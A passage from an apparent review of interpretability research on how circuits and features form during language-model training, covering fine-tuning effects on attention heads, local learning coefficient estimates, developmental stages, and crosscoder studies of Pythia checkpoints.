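Most models that people use are trained further after the period these checkpoints cover. Tigges and colleagues mention a study of entity tracking by Prakash and colleagues (2024), *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, which examined circuits in fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. It concluded that fine-tuning enhances mechanisms the model already has.

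Gao and Gao reached a similar conclusion for sentence labelling. They took 189 heads they had identified in the base version of Qwen3-4B and tested the same heads in the version tuned to follow instructions. This time the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", and each prompt also appeared with the two labels exchanged. The score was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the other label's. The base model's average score was 5.40 with the natural labels and 0.35 with the exchanged ones. Half the sum, 2.87, measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference, 2.52, measures how strongly it follows the meaning of the words.

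After instruction tuning, these two figures were 7.30 and 6.75. When Gao and Gao kept only the 189 heads at the last position of the prompt and replaced the output of all other heads there, the model retained 79% of its tendency to follow the examples. With 189 random heads instead, it retained none. The base model's heads evidently still produced most of this tendency after tuning. The test changed only the last position, so it did not show whether tuning had altered how the records at the labels form.

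They also conclude that tuning strengthened heads that suppress the meaning of the words. Removing one group of heads raised that part of the score by 4.9 in the tuned model, compared with about 2 in the base model. But this effect grew about 2.5-fold, roughly as much as the two parts of the score did, so tuning may have scaled up the whole computation rather than these heads in particular.

A smaller experiment shows that fine-tuning can change how much a model relies on existing heads. Gao and Gao fine-tuned the base model for 400 steps on labelling prompts, with many examples per prompt in one version and few in the other. In both versions, removing the reader heads did about three times as much damage as before fine-tuning. The effect of the heads that counteract a bias towards the most recent label hardly changed, although Gao and Gao had expected the version with many examples to strengthen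 them.

These comparisons use checkpoints only from before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether heads lost and regained their roles in between, as some did during pre-training.

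## Can the formation of an algorithm be detected without knowing the algorithm?

Researchers had to know what an induction head does before they could trace induction through Pythia's checkpoints, and progress measures for modular addition require knowing the key frequencies. Such measures cannot reveal a circuit that nobody has described. Two kinds of method work without such knowledge. One estimates the network's complexity at each checkpoint and looks for changes. The other splits the activations of several checkpoints into features and records when each feature appears. Both can show that something has changed, but researchers still have to work out what.

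### A count of the weights that matter

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how fast the set of weights with loss below a limit $\epsilon$ shrinks as $\epsilon$ decreases. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ whose best value is 0. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below $\epsilon$ for all $w$ between $-\sqrt\epsilon$ and $\sqrt\epsilon$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. The LLC is the exponent of $\epsilon$, so it is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2.

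With many weights, the length becomes a volume $V$, and apart from a logarithmic factor

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC. Each weight with an independent quadratic effect on the loss adds 1/2, a weight with a quartic effect adds 1/4, and a weight with no effect adds nothing. Twice the LLC is therefore something like a count of the weights in use. The steepness of the curve makes no difference, since $100w^2$ also gives 1/2.

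Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that lets the weights wander at random near their current setting $w^*$ and measures how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ is a setting that researchers choose. The average is over weights drawn with probability proportional to

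$$\exp\!\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

so low-loss settings are more likely, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the weights closer to $w^*$. In practice, a program draws them by taking gradient steps with added noise. For the single weight with $\gamma=0$, the average of $w^2$ is $1/(2n\beta)$ and the average of $w^4$ is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the estimator returns exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

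### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), members of the developmental interpretability programme, used this estimator to divide a training run into stages. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they trained a two-layer attention-only transformer with about 3 million weights on ordinary text. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off. They looked for what had changed within each stage only after setting these boundaries.

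| Training steps | What the network learned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which | Predictions come closest to the pair frequencies at the end of the stage |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens | Loss on these sequences falls relative to other text, and removing position information begins to do harm |
| 6,500–8,500 | First part of the induction circuit | Two first-layer heads attend more to the previous token |
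| 8,500–17,000 | Rest of the induction circuit | Two second-layer heads attend to earlier matches, and loss late in a passage falls relative to loss near its start |
| From 17,000 | Nothing identified | – |

The method detected the formation of induction heads, the best-known event in the training of such networks, without any definition of an induction head. The order of the stages is also similar to what Edelman and colleagues saw on Markov chains, where networks learned simpler statistics before the circuit formed. In four further runs with different initial weights and data order, the LLC curve showed the first four stages again. In three of the five runs, the last stage split into two.

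The correspondence is looser than it looks in the table. Previous-token attention began to appear in some first-layer heads in the second stage and kept rising in the fourth. The heads of the future induction circuit also began to read one another's outputs during the second stage, before their attention patterns measurably changed, and no stage boundary marks that event. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to show up in a measure of the whole network.

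In the third stage the LLC fell, although a new mechanism was forming. This does not fit easily with the standard transition in singular learning theory, in which complexity rises in exchange for accuracy. The researchers saw a longer decline in a second transformer, trained on in-context linear regression. Between 40,000 and 320,000 steps, many weights in its normalization layers went to zero, and the transformer became worse at handling inputs of unusual size. They suggest that the vanishing weights explain part of the decline, but they do not offer a full explanation.

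In the regression network, older statistics based on the curvature of the loss revealed only one of the four boundaries that the LLC curve revealed. This makes it less likely that just any measure of the loss near the current weights would have worked as well as the LLC.

The paper's title claims that degeneracy, the freedom to change the weights without changing the loss, *drives* development. The experiments show only that the two change together, and the paper leaves establishing a causal connection to future work.

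### The same estimate for one attention head

A single number for the whole network cannot show where a change takes place. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore let only one head's weights wander and held all others fixed. If $v$ stands for that head's weights and $u^*$ for the rest, the estimate becomes

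$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_v[\ell'_n(u^*,v)] - \ell'_n(u^*,v^*)\right)$$

The prime means that the loss may be computed on a different set of texts than the training data, so researchers can ask, for example, how much of a head's complexity concerns code.

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of two-layer transformer, with eight heads per layer. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When a standard clustering program grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps. In the second layer, heads with higher final estimates had memorized more multigrams, while the induction heads and a bracket-matching head had lower estimates. A measure of complexity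 should give this result, because a short rule can describe induction but not a long list of phrases.

The match is easier to achieve than it sounds, because "multigram head" was the label for every head that fitted none of the other types. The two induction heads provided a stronger test. Their final estimates were almost identical on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code, so Wang and colleagues predicted that it had specialized in patterns typical of code. Ablation supported this prediction, since removing that head did the most damage on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, and removing the other did not have the same selective effect.

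The refined estimates also led to the discovery of a previously unidentified circuit. Wang and colleagues suspected that complex multigrams require heads in both layers to work together, and that the first-layer heads stop handling some simple multigrams to make room. To check, they measured the loss on text predictions from a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams. From about the third stage, the complexity of the first-layer multigram heads fell on this data. Ablations had not suggested this drop, because these heads appeared to be involved in multigrams throughout training.

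One first-layer head had indeed changed roles. At step 8,500, removing it affected one set of multigrams. At the end of training, removing it affected the closing of brackets and quotation marks, as did removing one of the second-layer heads. The researchers then changed only what that second-layer head received from the first-layer multigram heads. This raised loss on nested brackets, where a quotation ends inside a parenthesis, starting at about the point in training they had predicted. By the end of training, it had only a small effect on single pairs of brackets. Measurements of how strongly each head reads another's output were consistent with this account.

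In this case, researchers used a measure that doesn't require knowing the algorithm to find where in the network and when in training a circuit might have formed. The evidence that the circuit existed came from ablations and from examples the researchers read themselves.

### How far to trust the estimates

The LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but a network is seldom at one during training. For example, if a model has a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$ and current value 1, and $n\beta=10$ and $\gamma=20$, the randomly drawn weights drift towards 0, where the loss is lower. The estimate is then about −7, which is meaningless as a measure of complexity. Raising $\gamma$ to 10,000 keeps the drawn weights near 1 and brings the estimate to −0.04. Hoogland and colleagues report that strong localization gave stable estimates throughout training, but this example shows that a stable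 estimate can be wrong. They say it is an open problem why the method gives sensible results away from a minimum.

Localization also distorts estimates at a true minimum. For the loss $w^2$ the estimator then returns

$$\frac{n\beta}{2n\beta+\gamma}$$

which equals 1/2 only if $\gamma$ is zero. In the language model, $n\beta$ was about 22 and $\gamma$ at least 100, so a weight of this kind would have counted for at most 0.15. A steeper curve would bring the figure closer to 1/2. The estimates therefore depend on curvature, although the quantity they are meant to estimate does not.

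Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their estimates are accurate, because nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer. They still expect the estimates to be in the right order, so a head with a higher estimate should be more complex. Most of their conclusions depend only on this order, as does the search for rises and falls in one network's curve.

The boundaries between stages also depend on how researchers space the checkpoints, how much they smooth the curve, whether they plot it against time or its logarithm, and how flat it must be to count as level. Once researchers fix these settings, a program can find the stages without further judgment. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so each new kind of network needs its own calibration. For the two-layer language model, the estimates took about 200 hours on an A100 processor.

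### A shared dictionary for several checkpoints

The second family of methods starts from features, which are directions in a network's activations that tend to be active on one kind of input. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to compare training checkpoints, layers and model sizes, and reports that concepts emerge at thresholds in both training time and model size.

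Separate autoencoders make it hard to follow an individual feature, because feature 12 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 12 in the next. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary for all checkpoints. It reads the activations $a^\theta$ of every checkpoint $\theta$ on the same token and combines them into one list of feature activations $f$. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list:

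$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\,a^\theta + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^\theta = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^\theta$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

$$\sum_\theta \lVert a^\theta-\hat a^\theta\rVert^2 + \lambda_s\sum_\theta\sum_i \Omega\big(f_i\,\lVert W^\theta_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\big)$$

where $\Omega$ grows with its input and $\lambda_s$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $W^\theta_{\text{dec},i}$ at each checkpoint, and the length of that vector indicates how strongly the feature is present there. For example, if a feature has activation 2 and its vector has length 0 at step 500 and 1.5 at step 10,000, it contributes nothing to the first reconstruction and a vector of length 3 to the second. The penalty discourages the crosscoder from keeping a vector long at a checkpoint where it does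 not help.

### Statistics first, features later

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia 160M and 6.9B across 32 checkpoints. Their largest dictionary had 98,304 features. Some features existed before training, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Around the same step, feature directions changed so much that those before and after were nearly at right angles. They then turned slowly, and most features that had formed lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints.

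By step 1,000 the loss had already fallen a long way, which Ge and colleagues attribute to the model learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Its predictions quickly approached those frequencies, and its loss approached the lowest value possible using only those frequencies. They conclude that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase.

As further evidence, they measured how much room the features take up. The dimensionality of feature $i$ is

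$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. Two features of equal length count as 1 each if they are at right angles, and as 1/2 each if they point the same way. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. This fits a picture in which the features left over from initialization get compressed as new ones form.

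The first phase matches the first stage that Hoogland and colleagues found in a much smaller network, so two unrelated methods indicate that these networks learn pair statistics first. The name "feature-learning phase" is more debatable, because predicting from the current token alone requires little more than a distinct direction for each token, which random initial weights already provide. In the first two layers of Pythia 160M, most features existed from the start.

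Induction is a useful test because researchers know roughly when it forms in Pythia. Ge and colleagues searched the larger model for features that are active on the second occurrence of a repeated pair but not on the first. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, which roughly matches the timing of the attention heads. But most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000 (21 to 210 billion tokens), whereas induction heads form in Pythia models at about 2 billion tokens. The crosscoder recovered the order of the two mechanisms, but using it to date the second would have given a date that was much too late. One possible reason is that a working head forms first and the model develops specialized features from its output later. The crosscoder also covers only one layer.

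Ge and colleagues also report that more complex features tend to emerge later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

To test causation, they ranked features by their estimated effect on three tasks: induction, indirect objects, and subject-verb agreement. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of the top features destroyed performance, and keeping only a few tens largely restored it. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that mark the intervening phrase, or its end, appeared later, and which of these mattered most changed during training. This turnover resembles the replacement of attention heads in the same family of models.

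### A feature can be present and not matter

The length of a feature's vector shows that it is present, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore compared checkpoints by the damage that removing a feature does. For subject–verb agreement, they define

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong verb}) - \log p(\text{right verb})$$

and call the rise in $m$ when a feature is set to zero its indirect effect, IE. The relative indirect effect for checkpoints 1 and 2 is

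$$\frac{|\text{IE}_2|}{|\text{IE}_1|+|\text{IE}_2|}$$

If removing a feature raises $m$ by 0.1 at the first checkpoint and 0.3 at the second, its relative effect is 0.75. The effects were estimated from gradients, and the most important features were then checked by removing them one at a time. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, the relative effect had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the outcome of these removals, compared with 0.32 for vector lengths. In other comparisons the two measures were closer, and vector lengths occasionally did better.

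Their crosscoders covered two or three checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia, accuracy on agreement rose from near 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. The next table gives each feature's share of the total effect at three checkpoints.

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
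| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reaction" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that detectors for particular tokens give way to detectors for grammatical classes, and that this shift continues after accuracy has levelled off. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, many early features responded to only one language. Later features, such as a detector for words meaning "boss", responded to several. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, which they link to the more complex agreement rules of Hindi and Arabic.

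The researchers labelled the features by hand and acknowledge that this is partly subjective. Their dictionary also leaves out much of what the finished Pythia model computes. Replacing the middle layer's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the final checkpoint's loss by 0.54, lowering the correct token's probability by about 40% on a geometric average. After 1 billion tokens of training, the increase was only 0.03. The late features may therefore describe the model less completely than the early ones.

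### Is it the same feature?

In a crosscoder, two checkpoints share a feature if directions in both are active on the same tokens. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages merging unrelated features, which would add noise to the reconstruction, and splitting one feature into several, which would waste space in the dictionary. They nevertheless found that some very active features had split into near-duplicates with slightly different patterns. Such a split could look like one feature disappearing as another forms.

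The shared activations create a subtler difficulty. Later checkpoints help determine when a feature counts as active, even when researchers use that feature to describe an early checkpoint. The early network may have a direction that loosely correlates with a concept only the later network computes. Ge and colleagues compared vector lengths with the error of linear probes trained separately at each checkpoint to predict whether a feature was active. Longer vectors went with lower probe error (average correlation −0.87). This is good evidence that the information is available at the checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the network uses it there.

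Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate autoencoder at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia 160M and 410M, in four layers per model, rather than using shared activations. They then paired features from neighbouring checkpoints to maximize the total correlation between their activations on 20,000 tokens, and rejected pairs with a correlation below 0.5. An unmatched feature counts as born or dead, but a feature can also go unmatched because one of the autoencoders failed to recover it.

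Only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger stayed matched at four or more of the six checkpoints after initialization. By step 1,000, 73% of these features in the smaller model and 59% in the larger were already present, although the smaller model's loss was still above 5, compared with about 2.9 at the end. About a third were weakly active even before training. Stecher and colleagues call these features a scaffold and tested their importance by removing them all at once. The table shows the resulting increase in loss, with 95% confidence intervals.

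| Features removed together | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similarly broad, but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Similar firing rate, with no narrower features nested inside | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the persistent features clearly matter more than either comparison group. In the smaller model, the intervals in the first two rows overlap widely, so the evidence that persistence itself matters is weak. The paper describes the ablation in one place as setting features to zero and in another as replacing them with their average, which are different tests. Most of the damage came from features that mark boundaries between bytes, so the scaffold has more to do with basic text handling than with concepts.

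The persistent features were already active on much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but the directions they wrote to the residual stream changed almost completely in between. When the researchers put the directions from step 1,000 into the finished models, loss rose by 0.96 and 0.61, slightly more than when they removed the features. These features therefore formed in the first 1% of training if formation is dated by which tokens activate them, but not if it is dated by their effects on the model.

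All of these feature studies find rapid change in Pythia around step 1,000, when induction heads also form. This agreement is encouraging, but the rising step size that complicates the German circuit's early history could have contributed to all of them. Stecher and colleagues have no checkpoint between initialization and step 1,000, so they cannot tell when in that interval their features appeared.

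### Description or forecast

A method that works without knowing the algorithm would be most valuable if it could warn of a new ability before it appeared. None of the experiments described here did this. Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the whole run before they marked its stages, and a plateau in such a curve does not show what will happen next. Ge and colleagues needed later checkpoints to define the features they traced back to earlier ones. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints partly from jumps in accuracy, so the ability had already appeared.

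Stecher and colleagues came closest. They used a simple statistical model to predict whether a feature would belong to the persistent group from six of its properties at step 1,000, such as how many tokens it was active on. Given one feature that would and one that would not, the predictor ranked them correctly about four times in five. It was fitted and tested on features from the same finished run, however, and has not yet been tried on a new one. The matching method may also account for some of the result, because a feature that is active on many tokens gives a more reliable correlation and is easier to pair with its successor. Most importantly, predicting that a feature will persist does not show what the network will learn to do.

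Forecasts exist for particular cases. Aoyama and colleagues have a formula for induction heads, but it doesn't use measurements of the network's interior, and it applies to a circuit researchers already know. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2024 workshop paper by Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues on predicting grokking from the loss landscape, but researchers had already seen grokking many times.

In a convincing test, researchers would fix a measure and its threshold using some training runs, then use them to make forecasts partway through another run, before its later checkpoints exist. Each forecast would have to specify an ability and the range of training steps in which it should appear, and researchers would have to count false alarms as well as successes. The LLC could in principle be tested this way, because estimating it requires only the current weights and some data. A crosscoder trained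 on the checkpoints available so far could show new features as they arise, but not features that have yet to begin forming.
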